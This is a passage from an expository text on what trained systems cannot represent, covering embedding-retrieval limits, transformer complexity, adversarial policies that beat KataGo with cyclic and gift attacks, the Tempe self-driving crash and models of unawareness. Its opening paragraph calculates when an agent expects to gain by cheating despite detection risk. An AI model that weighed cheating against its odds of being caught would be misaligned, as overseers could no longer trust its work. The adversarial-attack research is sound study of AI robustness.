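But the safeguard depends on the stakes. An agent that cannot believe the risk of detection is below 90% expects to lose by cheating for a prize of 100 points. If the prize is 2,000, however, it expects 0.1 × 2,000 − 0.9 × 100 = 110 points from cheating even at a 90% risk, compared with 10 for honesty. At that risk, it expects more from cheating than from honesty whenever the prize is above 1,000. The agent's pessimism makes it robust to changes in the true risk, as the theorem guarantees, but its designers would also have to know in advance the largest prize it will encounter.

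## Problems a fixed architecture cannot express

The experiments on sycophancy could not show whether a language model lacks a hypothesis or has it but doesn't use it. Some other systems have a part simple enough that mathematicians can prove what it cannot express, however it is trained. Embedding search is the easiest example to follow because its last step is a single multiplication of vectors.

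An embedding model turns each document into a vector, which is a list of d numbers, and stores it. It turns each query into d numbers too, and scores every document by the inner product, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The user sees the documents with the highest scores. The network that produces the vectors can be any size, but it can affect the ranking only through those d numbers.

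Suppose d is 1, and three documents have the values 1, 2 and 3. A positive query ranks 3 and 2 highest, a negative query ranks 1 and 2 highest, and a query of zero ties all three. No query returns documents 1 and 3 as the top two. Other values don't help, because one document always lies between the other two or ties with one of them.

With d = 2, the constraint is only slightly looser. If four documents lie at north (0, 1), east (1, 0), south (0, −1) and west (−1, 0), a query (a, b) gives them the scores b, a, −b and −a. For north and south to be the top two, both b and −b would have to be larger than both a and −a. This is impossible because one of b and −b is zero or less, and one of a and −a is zero or more. East and west cannot be the top two for the same reason.

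It would be natural to expect that more documents always need more dimensions. For pairs they don't. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *ℝ²ᵏ is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-k Retrieval*, prove that 2k dimensions are enough to return every set of up to k documents, however large the collection. For pairs that means four. Their construction places the documents along a curve, giving document t the vector (t, t², t³, t⁴). To retrieve documents a and b, use the query

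(2ab(a+b), −(a² + 4ab + b²), 2(a+b), −1).

Multiplying out gives document t a score of a²b² − (t−a)²(t−b)². The two wanted documents score a²b², and all others score lower. For example, the query for documents 1 and 3 is (24, −22, 8, −1), which gives documents 1 to 4 the scores 9, 8, 9 and 0. So the pair that was impossible in one dimension is possible in four, and would still be possible with a billion documents.

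However, ordinary 32-bit numbers are not precise enough to distinguish some of the scores. The query for documents 998 and 1,000 gives each of them a score of about 996 billion and gives document 999 exactly 1 less, but a 32-bit number holds only about seven significant digits.

### Requiring a gap between the scores

In *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) ask how many dimensions a retrieval system needs if all vectors have length 1 and every relevant document must outscore every irrelevant one by a fixed margin, 2γ.

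1. Take two different sets of k documents. Some document i is only in the first, and some document j only in the second. The first set's query must put i ahead of j by at least 2γ, and the second set's query must put j ahead of i by as much.
2. Two queries that disagree this much must lie at least 2γ apart.
3. Balls of radius γ around all the queries therefore do not overlap, and they all fit inside one ball of radius 1 + γ.
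4. Volume grows with the d-th power of the radius, so there is room for at most (1 + 1/γ)^d queries.

Since n documents have C(n, k) sets of size k, this gives

d ≥ ln C(n, k) / ln(1 + 1/γ).

For a gap of 0.2, there can be at most 11^d sets, where d is the number of embedding dimensions. A hundred documents make 4,950 pairs, so d must be at least 4. For a million documents, d must be at least 12 for pairs and 3,296 for sets of a thousand. For a billion documents and sets of a thousand, d must be at least 6,177, which is more than the 4,096 dimensions of the largest embeddings in research use.

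The first version of the paper based its bound on *sign rank*, the smallest number of dimensions in which all relevant documents can score above zero and all irrelevant ones below it. The current version keeps that proof in an appendix as correct but weaker, because sign rank requires no gap between relevant and irrelevant scores. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2026) shows that the sign rank is exactly 5 for all pairs drawn from seven or more documents.

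The bound with a gap is correct too, but its most alarming figures assume a gap that no system could achieve. In a later version of their paper, Wang and colleagues show that when a collection is much larger than k, the gap cannot exceed about 1/√k in any number of dimensions. For sets of 100, that limit is about 0.1, so a gap of 0.2 is impossible. Bangachev and colleagues prove that a number of dimensions proportional to k ln n is enough for a gap close to the largest possible. Going from a million documents to a billion multiplies ln n by only 1.5, so a large k is a much greater obstacle than a large collection.

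How much this matters depends on how many different sets of documents a search engine has to return. Weller and colleagues argue that users can ask for nearly any combination by joining conditions, as in a query from the QUEST benchmark for novels from 1849 or novels by George Sand. QUEST has 325,000 documents and 20 relevant ones per query, which makes about 7 × 10⁹¹ possible sets, but it tests only 3,357 queries. Nobody will ever ask for most of those sets, so a system's failure to return them would not affect users.

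### Fitting the vectors to the answers

Weller and colleagues also tested the limit by experiment. Instead of using a language model, they had an optimiser directly adjust one vector for each document and one for every possible pair of documents. They gave the optimiser the correct answers, so its task was at least as easy as any real model's. For each number of dimensions, they added documents until the optimiser could no longer get every pair right. It could handle 10 documents with four dimensions, 36 with ten, 120 with twenty and 626 with 45. A cubic curve fits these results closely, and extending it gives about 4 million documents for 1,024 dimensions and 250 million for 4,096. They concluded that even the largest embeddings cannot represent all pairs at the scale of the web.

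But the four-dimensional curve above handles any number of documents, so when the optimiser failed after 10, it was missing solutions that existed. The experiment used a standard training objective called InfoNCE. When Bangachev and colleagues repeated it with the sigmoid loss instead, the optimiser needed close to five dimensions almost regardless of the number of documents. Wang and colleagues got much better results by giving the optimiser less freedom. They fixed each query as the average of its documents' vectors and adjusted only the document vectors, and the dimensions required then grew no faster than the logarithm of the collection size. Neither change could have helped if the space had been too small. The cubic curve therefore measures how well one training method searches, and its extrapolation to the web is weak evidence of what vectors can express.

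### Who likes quokkas?

Weller and colleagues built a dataset called LIMIT to test real models. It has 50,000 short documents, each listing things an invented person likes, and 1,000 queries such as "who likes quokkas?" Exactly two documents answer each query. All the answers come from the same 46 documents, and the queries cover nearly all of the 1,035 possible pairs. A smaller version of the dataset has only these 46 documents.

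They scored the systems by recall, the share of the relevant documents that appear among the top results.

| System | Kind | Recall in the top 100 of 50,000 | Recall in the top 2 of 46 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promptriever | One vector per document | 18.9% | 54.3% |
| GritLM | One vector | 12.9% | 38.4% |
| Gemini Embedding | One vector | 10.0% | 33.7% |
| E5-Mistral | One vector | 8.3% | 29.5% |
| Qwen3 Embedding | One vector | 4.8% | 19.0% |
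| Snowflake Arctic | One vector | 3.3% | 19.4% |
| GTE-ModernColBERT | One vector per token | 54.8% | 83.5% |
| BM25 | Word matching | 93.6% | 97.8% |

The leading embedding models of 2025 did far worse than BM25, a formula from the 1990s that counts matching words. ModernColBERT scored between them. It keeps a separate vector for each token (a word or part of one), finds the best match in the document for every token of the query, and adds up the scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model that read all 46 documents and all 1,000 queries together, answered every query correctly. BM25 depends on shared words, however, so its score fell by nearly 90% when Weller and colleagues replaced the items in the documents with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses". It then scored below most of the embedding models.

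A shortage of dimensions does not explain these failures. The models have between 1,024 and 4,096 dimensions, and *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings* (Archish S, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) points out that five are enough for LIMIT. Even the optimiser that did so badly with free vectors could fit 46 documents in 12 dimensions. Weller and colleagues acknowledge that this suggests "other architectural weaknesses". When they trained an embedding model on the test queries, it put 96.5% of the right documents in the top two. By the test of retraining, the model can therefore express these queries.

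The models fail to learn a rule that carries over to new queries. After training on similar questions about other items, the same model found only 2.8% of the right documents in its top ten. S and colleagues split the LIMIT queries at random into training and test sets. Training raised a single-vector model's recall in the top ten from about 1% to about 40%, and that of a model with one vector per token from 40% to 98%. It also reduced recall on a standard web-search benchmark, by more than 40% for the single-vector model and about 1% for the other.

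Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) separated the two explanations in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard Even When Vector Retrieval Is Geometrically Easy*, using 20 datasets, most of them more realistic than LIMIT. They kept a model's document vectors fixed and computed a good vector for each query directly from the correct answers. On nearly all the datasets these vectors achieved recall above 95%, even when DistilBERT, a small and old model, embedded the documents. The models' own query vectors rarely reached 50%. On BRIGHT, a benchmark whose queries require reasoning, a fine-tuned Qwen3 model had 98% recall on its training queries and 25% on new ones. They note that better query encoders may exist, since these figures depend on how they trained theirs.

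A single vector is the wrong form of representation for some search tasks. Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues (*Retrieval Needs Multivectors*, 2026) construct a family of tasks in which single-vector embeddings must grow exponentially to rank all relevant documents above all irrelevant ones, while embeddings with several vectors need only polynomial growth. On the paper's benchmark, fine-tuning substantially improved multi-vector models but barely improved single-vector ones.

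### Predicting missing links

The same multiplication appears at the end of many systems that fill gaps in knowledge graphs. A knowledge graph stores facts as triples, such as a drug, the relation "treats" and a disease. Given the first two, the system ranks every entity in the graph as a candidate for the third. Most such systems combine the drug and the relation into one vector and take its inner product with each candidate's vector.

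*On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-based Link Prediction* (Badreddine, van Krieken and Serafini, 2026) shows that vectors need at least N − 1 dimensions to produce every possible ranking of N entities. With one dimension and three entities, for example, only two of the six rankings are possible. Industrial graphs have between 100,000 and a billion entities, but their embeddings have only between 100 and 10,000 dimensions, so these embeddings cannot produce most rankings.

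No application needs every ranking, so it is more useful to ask how many dimensions a particular graph requires. If no query has more than c correct answers, 2c + 1 dimensions are enough to separate correct from incorrect answers for every query. In FB15k-237, a common benchmark with 14,541 entities, one query has 4,364 correct answers, which gives 8,729 dimensions. Reordering the entities so that correct answers tend to be adjacent reduces this to 1,185. For openbiolink, a biomedical graph with 180,992 entities, the reduced figure is 8,471. These numbers are sufficient, but the minimum may be much lower, and computing it is intractable in general.

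Badreddine and colleagues also tried a remedy in which the system turns scores into probabilities several times, using different vectors each time, and averages the results. The averaging is non-linear in the scores, so it avoids the limit without longer vectors. With four components and 1,000 dimensions, it improved the ranking of correct answers on the three larger graphs and made almost no difference on FB15k-237, which matches the theory.

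Part of the gain, however, comes from a small network that the remedy adds before the averaging. On ogbl-biokg, a graph of 93,773 entities, a standard model called DistMult scored 0.801 (on a scale where 1 means that the correct answer always comes first). Adding the network with only one component, which leaves the original bottleneck in place, raised the score to 0.821. Averaging four components raised it to 0.837, so less than half of the improvement came from removing the bottleneck.

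### What a transformer can compute in one pass

Current language models use an architecture called the transformer, which passes its input through a fixed number of layers. Each layer processes all positions of the text at once. One pass can therefore do many computations in parallel, but only a fixed number of steps in sequence.

One example is the problem of finding where each of five cups in a row ends up after a list of n shuffles, each of which rearranges all five. A person can work through the list and remember only the current arrangement. A parallel machine can combine neighbouring shuffles in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on until one shuffle remains. This takes ten rounds for 1,024 shuffles and twenty for about a million, so a machine with a fixed number of rounds eventually runs out of rounds as the list grows.

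A transformer might have a cleverer method, and ruling that out requires complexity theory. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal, 2023) considers transformers with a fixed number of layers whose internal numbers have about log n bits for an input of length n. It proves that circuits in a class called TC⁰ can simulate any such transformer. These circuits have a fixed depth, a size that grows polynomially with n, and gates that can take a majority vote. The five-cups problem is among the hardest in a class called NC¹, which contains TC⁰. If NC¹ is strictly larger, as is usually assumed, no such transformer can solve the cups problem in one pass for lists of every length. Under a similar assumption, no such transformer can decide in general whether a route exists between two points in a network.

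These results hold for a single transformer given inputs of unlimited length. Some transformer is large enough to handle lists of up to a thousand shuffles. The theorem does not give the length at which a particular model will fail, whereas the one-dimensional search engine fails as soon as it has three documents.

Writing out intermediate steps lets a transformer solve more problems. If the model writes down the arrangement after each shuffle, the text serves as its memory, and each pass only has to combine the last arrangement with the next shuffle, which it can do easily. Merrill and Sabharwal's *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024) shows how the gain depends on the number of steps written. If the number grows with log n, the gain is small. With a small change to the architecture, a number proportional to n is enough for the cups and for every other problem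 that a machine with fixed memory can solve while reading its input once. With polynomially many steps, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

Two of their papers from 2025 help explain where the gain comes from. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* considers blank tokens, which give the model more room to work in parallel but no extra sequential steps. Even with polynomially many of them, the model stays within TC⁰. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* shows that letting the number of layers grow with log n is enough to solve both the cups problem and the route problem. A single pass through a fixed number of layers has too few sequential steps for these problems, and a model can get more from added layers or from the text it writes.

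The limits on one pass therefore do not apply to a language model that reasons at length before it answers, as current ones do. Its weights are the same, but the system now includes space to write intermediate steps, which is the simplest case of a model building its own notation. The theorems do not show whether training will teach a model to use that space well.

### Can't a neural network represent anything?

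In 1989, George Cybenko and, independently, Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White proved universal approximation theorems, which show that neural networks with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded region as closely as one likes. These theorems seem to leave few problems that neural networks cannot express.

The universal approximation theorems guarantee that, for each function and tolerance, some network is large enough to approximate the function within that tolerance. The size needed depends on both, so a given network can still have an approximation error that no training removes. The theorems also apply only to the part of a system that is free to grow. In the search engine with d = 1, documents 1 and 3 could never be the top two results, even if a universal approximator produced the query's number.

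The theorems also don't guarantee that training will find the right network. Wikum and colleagues prove that it can fail to, using an artificial search task based on parity (whether a count is odd or even). Each query is a list of P keywords, marked present or absent. Each document has a short code of zeros and ones, and each digit of the correct document's code depends on whether the query contains an odd or even number of keywords from a secret group. A small network with one hidden layer can retrieve the right documents every time. But a learner that has access to its data only through averages needs a number of measurements exponential in P to do noticeably better than chance. Under certain conditions on precision and batch size, this result applies to gradient descent on batches of examples, the usual method of training neural networks.

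Averages don't help here because adding or removing a single keyword from the group turns an odd count into an even one. With 40 keywords there are about a trillion possible groups for each digit, and a guess that is wrong by one keyword predicts no better than chance. But a learner that sees individual examples can treat each as an equation and solve for the groups, and 80 random examples are almost certain to be enough. The problem can be expressed and the data are sufficient, so this is a failure of search, even though more of the same search would be hopeless in practice.

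The theorems are also silent about inputs outside the region. The network in Wikum and colleagues' proof computes parity with a zigzag line, which is 1 at even counts and −1 at odd ones. For counts t from 0 to 4 the line is

1 − 2r(t) + 4r(t−1) − 4r(t−2) + 4r(t−3),

where r(x) is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. At 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 this gives 1, −1, 1, −1 and 1, as it should. At 5 it gives 3 instead of −1, and from there it keeps rising in a straight line, so it calls every larger count even. To follow the pattern further, the network needs another hidden unit for each additional keyword.

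## Go programs that misjudge circular groups

Wikum and colleagues designed the parity task so that training would miss a rule that a small network can express. Nobody designed Go to make training fail, but programs that play it far better than any human misjudge circular groups, a shape that amateurs easily learn to handle.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the points of a grid, usually 19 by 19. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its *liberties*. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the whole group and removes it from the board. An empty point that a group surrounds is an *eye*. The opponent can play there only if the move fills the group's last liberty, so a group with two separate eyes cannot be captured. At the end, the player who holds more of the board wins.

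Groups without two eyes often race to capture each other. Suppose a black group forms a ring around some white stones, and other white stones surround the ring. The ring has five liberties and the white stones inside it have seven, with none in common. White needs five moves to capture the ring and Black needs seven to capture the stones inside, so a human player can tell by counting that Black loses whoever moves first.

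### A search guided by a network

KataGo is the strongest open-source Go program. Its neural network takes a position and returns a *policy*, which gives each possible next move a probability, and a *value*, which estimates the chance of winning. A tree search then plays out promising moves and runs the network on the positions they lead to. In an undated Go Magic interview, *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, the program's creator describes its training as a loop. The network plays better with search than without it, so KataGo plays against itself using both. The network learns to predict that stronger play, which makes the next round of search stronger too.

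When it is KataGo's turn at some point in the tree, the search follows the move c with the highest

V(c) + α · P(c) · √(N − 1) / (1 + n(c)).

Here V(c) is the average value of the positions examined so far after that move, P(c) is the move's policy, n(c) is the number of positions examined after it, N is the number examined from the current point, and α is a constant. The first term favours moves that have led to high-value positions, and the second favours moves that have a high policy but have rarely been tried. With α = 1 and N = 10,001, a move with a policy of 0.001 gets a bonus of 0.1 if the search has never tried it, but only 0.01 after nine tries. If the network also misjudges the positions that follow, the search is unlikely to return to that move.

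Go programmers measure search in *visits*, roughly the number of positions that the program examines before each move.

### An adversary trained on a single opponent

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo. They started with a random network and had it play against a frozen copy of KataGo, learning only from its own moves. When this adversary searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. They gradually strengthened its opponents, from early KataGo networks without search to the best network of 2022 with 131,072 search visits per move.

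An earlier adversary made KataGo pass too soon when KataGo played without search. Wang and colleagues blocked this by forbidding such passes, and the next adversary found the *cyclic attack*, in which it gets KataGo to build a ring around a small group, then surrounds and captures the ring.

Training this adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It beat the undefended 2022 network in all 1,000 games when KataGo played without search, and in 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits. Wang and colleagues estimate that the network is already better than any human at about 128 visits. The adversary won 82% of 50 games at a million visits and 72% of 50 games at ten million, where KataGo needs more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

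The adversary plays poorly against anyone else. A novice on the research team beat it by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. It played more than 2,300 games on KGS, a public Go server, and earned a novice's rank of about 17 kyu.

### How the ring is lost

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the method from the adversary's games and used it without computer help. In one game, Pelrine played White against KataGo, which used 100,000 visits a move. By move 36, White had placed a small group near the upper right for KataGo to surround. By move 95, White had arranged the stones so that Black's best move was to fill the gap in the ring. White had surrounded the ring by move 122, although Black could still have defended it. By move 210, none of Black's stones in that area could escape, and KataGo resigned.

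Another game shows how late the program detects the danger. Pelrine played JBXKata005, a version of KataGo and the strongest bot available on KGS at the time. At move 189 the bot's ring still had several liberties but could not be saved. The bot played on for nearly forty moves until Pelrine captured the ring, and resigned at move 237. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against this bot, and also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone.

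KataGo's estimates show the same delay. Against the adversary, KataGo typically put its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, then suddenly reversed this estimate, often just one move before it lost the ring.

### What more search can do

Searching more corrects some of these mistakes, but not all. Wang and colleagues took ten positions in which KataGo had made a losing move with 1,600 visits, and found that 500,000 visits were enough for it to choose a winning move in eight of them. They also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits. With a billion visits, it still chose a losing move in all five.

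The trap works only if the capture is too many moves ahead for the search to find. In a sample of 25 games that KataGo lost with ten million visits, the fastest capture came an average of 8.4 moves after its last chance to save the game. In 25 games with much less search, the average was 6.4. With 200 legal moves a turn, there are about 2.6 × 10¹⁸ sequences of eight moves, so ten million visits can cover only a tiny share of them. The search relies on the same network that misjudges the ring to select which sequences to examine.

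### Three defences

From December 2022, 0.08% of the practice games in KataGo's training run started from positions where a cyclic attack was already under way. This worked against the original adversary, which lost all 50 games against a network from May 2023 even when KataGo used only 32 visits. But when Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against networks trained this way, it won 47% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits and 17.5% at 100,000.

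Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, attacked later versions of KataGo and tried two defences of their own. For every row of the table, the researchers had trained the adversary against the program it attacked or a closely related one.

| Program | Defence | Visits a move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | None | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022 | None | 10,000,000 | 72% |
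| KataGo, May 2023 | Practice on circular positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | More of this practice | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | The same, with positions from newer attacks | 65,536 | 56% |
| Retrained KataGo, 2024 | Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program, 2024 | A vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The adversaries had different amounts of training, so the rows can't be used to rank the defences. For example, the rise from 47% to 65% doesn't necessarily mean that KataGo became weaker during 2023.

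In the nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues alternately trained KataGo against the latest adversary and trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. With modest search, each new version of KataGo usually beat every adversary it had already met. The final adversary still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits, having used about a quarter as much computing power as the defender. All the adversaries attacked rings, but varied the size and position of the ring and the stones inside it. Humans find these variants about equally easy to defend against, but practice on one did not reliably prepare KataGo for the next.

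The defence did make attacks harder. Tseng and colleagues trained an adversary that had not taken part in the nine rounds. It won 81% of games against the final version at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096. The original adversary had won nearly all its games against the undefended program at 4,096 visits.

The December 2023 network also had a weakness that did not involve rings. In the *gift attack*, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then needs to recapture one. The rules forbid any move that repeats an earlier whole-board position, and the adversary has arranged the stones so that the recapture would do this. One of the adversary's dead groups therefore comes back to life. This attack won 91% of games at 512 visits, but it held up less well than the cyclic attacks when KataGo searched more. One of the network's inputs marks the moves this rule forbids, so the network had the relevant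 information but used it badly.

The third defence used a different kind of network. KataGo's was convolutional, so each layer mainly combines information from neighbouring points. Tseng and colleagues trained a new program with a vision transformer, whose layers can relate any two points on the board directly. The team's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, rates the new program just short of superhuman at 32,768 visits. An adversary trained against it won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. Even the original adversary, which had trained only against KataGo, won 2.5% of games against the new program at 512 visits.

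In the interview with Go Magic, Wu says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the circular positions it used to get wrong, because its developers added many more examples by hand, but he still calls the underlying problem unsolved. In 2026 KataGo released transformer networks of its own. AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, a notice from a company that sells Go analysis, reports that the new networks misread complicated fights less often. Nobody seems to have published an attempt to train an adversary against these networks.

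### Why rings?

Wu suggested in 2023 that the convolutional network had learned a local method for judging whether a group is safe, and that this method fails on large rings. A simplified way of counting liberties shows how this could happen. In a chain of twenty stones, each with one liberty of its own, every layer of the network passes a number from each stone to its neighbour on the right. This number is the stone's own liberty plus whatever it has just received from the left. The layer also does the same in the other direction. At each stone, the network then estimates the group's liberties by adding the stone's own liberty to the two numbers the stone receives.

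If the chain has two ends, the totals stop growing once the counts have reached both ends. After nineteen layers, every stone has the correct total of 20. If the chain closes into a ring, the counts keep going round and the same liberties are counted again. After thirty layers, each stone has added 30 from each side to its own 1, for a total of 61. A program that counts three times a ring's real liberties will predict wins in capturing races that it is about to lose.

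A study of KataGo's internal activity is consistent with this explanation. Wang and colleagues compared two positions that differed by one stone, which broke the ring in one of them. The network's activations were fairly similar up to layer 25, but a few channels in layer 26 differed strongly. Training on circular positions had changed the same channels similarly. This suggests where the network's treatment of rings goes wrong, but not that those channels count liberties.

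In the interview, Wu describes a second shortcut, for judging eyes. An eye is usually false, and will not protect the group, if the opponent controls at least two of the four points diagonally next to it. The stones around such an eye are often connected only through the eye, so the opponent can cut some of them off and capture them. In a ring, the same stones may also be connected the long way round, and then the eye is real. A player has to follow the group across the board to recognise this.

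The vision transformer's defeat shows that the weakness does not require convolution, even though both shortcuts are local. The architecture still seems to make a difference. Ju and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, compared a purely convolutional network with one that alternated convolutional and transformer layers, using 720 games that started from 24 positions already containing a ring. The original cyclic adversary succeeded against the convolutional network 70% of the time and against the mixed network 24% of the time. However, they did not train the adversary further, and KataGo's history shows that a defence that holds against an old adversary can fail against a new one.

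Tseng and colleagues think the likely remaining cause is self-play. A program that plays only copies of itself has little incentive to explore, and if neither side can attack a ring, neither learns to defend one. But Ju and colleagues tested rings on networks trained on a million games between strong human players, not on self-play. The convolutional network was still easy to attack, so self-play is not necessary for the weakness either.

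A shortage of examples fits all these results better. Wu says that circular groups are very rare in training, and strong human players seldom produce them. A shortcut that works on ordinary groups is therefore nearly always right, so the network gains little from learning a more complicated rule. Self-play keeps the examples rare, and the architecture affects how easily a network can learn the rule from them.

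### A blind spot or a missing concept?

KataGo's search uses the exact rules of Go, so it can represent every move of a cyclic attack and removes the right stones when it reaches the capture. The error is in how its network evaluates earlier positions. Tseng and colleagues write that these programs "fail to represent a feature (cyclic shapes)" that amateurs easily learn. This fairly describes the trained networks, but it doesn't rule out that different weights could represent the feature.

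Retraining suggests that some settings of KataGo's network can judge most circular groups correctly. New examples corrected the majority of its errors, so KataGo had learned to misjudge these groups, just as the agent who practised on fair coins learned to ignore the last toss. The earlier passing trick gives similar evidence. Near the end of those games, KataGo's prediction of the final score had a mean squared error of 49,742. The adversary's much smaller network had an error of 3.18 on the same games, so the size of KataGo's network was not the obstacle.

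It is less clear whether KataGo's network could learn a rule that covers every circular group. The proofs about what a fixed network cannot compute concern inputs of unlimited length, but a Go board has only 361 points, so some network is large enough to judge every position correctly. Nobody has shown whether one of KataGo's size is. Wu points out that circular groups can differ in their eyes, in the liberties they share with other groups, and in how many groups are fighting at once, and that these differences multiply. The remaining failures could mean that the network was trained on too few of the combinations, or that it is too small to represent the general rule.

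Researchers could help separate these explanations by training networks of several sizes on the same broad collection of circular positions, then testing them on kinds of ring excluded from training. If the small networks kept failing however many examples they received, while the large ones succeeded, that would be evidence that the small ones cannot express the rule.

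## Possibilities an agent has never considered

KataGo's search could at least represent the capture that its network failed to foresee, but some agents cannot represent the relevant possibility at all. *Reasoning about Unforeseen Possibilities During Policy Learning* (Innes, Lascarides and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a barley farmer who thinks he knows the best seed and fertiliser, until one year much of his crop comes up deformed. A neighbour tells him about two things he had never considered, the fungus that infected the crop and the fungicide that would protect the next one.

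Suppose a farmer thinks there is a 2% chance that hail will ruin the harvest. He also knows that a new seed variety might fail, but has no idea how often. He has never considered fungus. Svetlova and van Elst (2014), in *Decision-Theoretic Approaches to Non-Knowledge in Economics*, review how economists model these three cases. A single probability is enough for the hail. For the seed, many economists use a range of probabilities. The fungus requires a model in which the farmer's list of possible states is incomplete.

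Being unaware of a possibility resembles giving it a probability of zero, since evidence cannot raise the agent's probability in either case. But if a farmer has never considered fungus, an offer to sell him insurance against it makes him aware of the possibility. A farmer who had already given fungus a probability of zero would turn the offer down at any price.

### The crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) explains how the software treated her.

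The software classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It predicted the object's path from its past positions and from a goal typical of its class, such as continuing along a lane. The software assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, because the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". Whenever an object's classification changed, the software stopped using the object's past positions.

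| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
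| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors had tracked the pedestrian for more than four seconds before the software recognised an emergency. The software then delayed braking for another second, as Uber had designed it to do in case of false alarms. The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the human operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

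The software could have predicted from her speed that she would cross there if it had kept classifying her as a pedestrian, but it never classified her as one. With no suitable goal on its list and no memory of where she had been, it treated her as a new object each time it reclassified her. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's past positions. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber replayed the sensor data through the new version, which classified her correctly and began braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. The new version included several other changes, so the replay does not show how much the tracking history alone would have helped.

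### Why ordinary models leave no room for unawareness

Economists usually describe what an agent knows with a set Ω of possible states of the world. An event E is a set of states, such as all those in which it rains. K(E) is the set of states in which the agent knows that E has happened, and ¬ means "not". Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, added U(E), the set of states in which the agent is unaware of E, and placed three conditions on it:

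- *Plausibility*: an agent that is unaware of E does not know E, and does not know that it does not know E.
- *KU introspection*: the agent never knows that it is unaware of a particular event E.
- *AU introspection*: an agent that is unaware of E is also unaware of the event U(E), its own unawareness.

The standard model adds *necessitation*, K(Ω) = Ω, which means that the agent always knows that one of the states in Ω is the true one. These conditions together rule out unawareness:

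1. Suppose the agent is unaware of E. By AU introspection, it is also unaware of U(E).
2. By plausibility, it does not know that it does not know U(E).
3. By KU introspection, the agent never knows U(E). "The agent does not know U(E)" is therefore true in every state, so as an event it is the whole of Ω.
4. So the agent does not know Ω, which contradicts necessitation.

In symbols, U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)) ⊆ ¬K(¬K(U(E))) = ¬K(Ω) = ∅, so there is no state in which the agent is unaware of anything.

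Dekel and colleagues illustrate the problem with Sherlock Holmes's Dr Watson. A dog barks if a man breaks in, and a cat howls if a dog breaks in. One night both are silent, but Watson draws no conclusion and still thinks that a man, a dog or nobody could have broken in. He does not know that there was a human intruder, and does not know that he does not know, which looks like unawareness. This is true of him only when nobody broke in, so "Watson is unaware of a human intruder" and "nobody broke in" are the same event in the model. Watson never knows that nobody broke in, and he always knows that he does not know it. In the model, he is therefore aware of his own unawareness, when he is supposed to be unaware of it.

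Giving up necessitation does not help much. The standard model also assumes that if E implies F, an agent that knows E knows F. Every event implies Ω, so an agent that does not know Ω knows nothing. Dekel and colleagues also consider a weaker condition, that an agent aware of rain should at least know that rain implies rain. But every such tautology is true in all states, so the model represents them all as the same event, Ω. An agent that is unaware of one thing does not know Ω, so it would have to be unaware of everything. Rathke (2023), in *On the state-space model of unawareness*, replies that an unaware agent violates necessitation anyway, so the condition cannot count against the standard model. He proposes a revised version that allows unawareness, but his agent still does not know Ω or any tautology that the model represents as Ω.

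### Giving each agent its own vocabulary

*Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2004) avoids the contradiction by using several state spaces, some with richer vocabularies than others. In the barley example, one space might describe only the rain, and a richer one both the rain and the fungus. When the true state is "rain and fungus", the farmer considers only the state "rain", from the poorer space. That state belongs neither to the event "there is fungus" nor to its negation, because the poorer space has no vocabulary for fungus.

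This blocks the last step of the proof. Here the negation of an event includes only states whose vocabulary can describe that event. "The farmer does not know that he is unaware of fungus" is therefore true only in states that can describe fungus. The farmer has no such states in mind, so he does not know that this statement is true. He still knows every tautology he can express.

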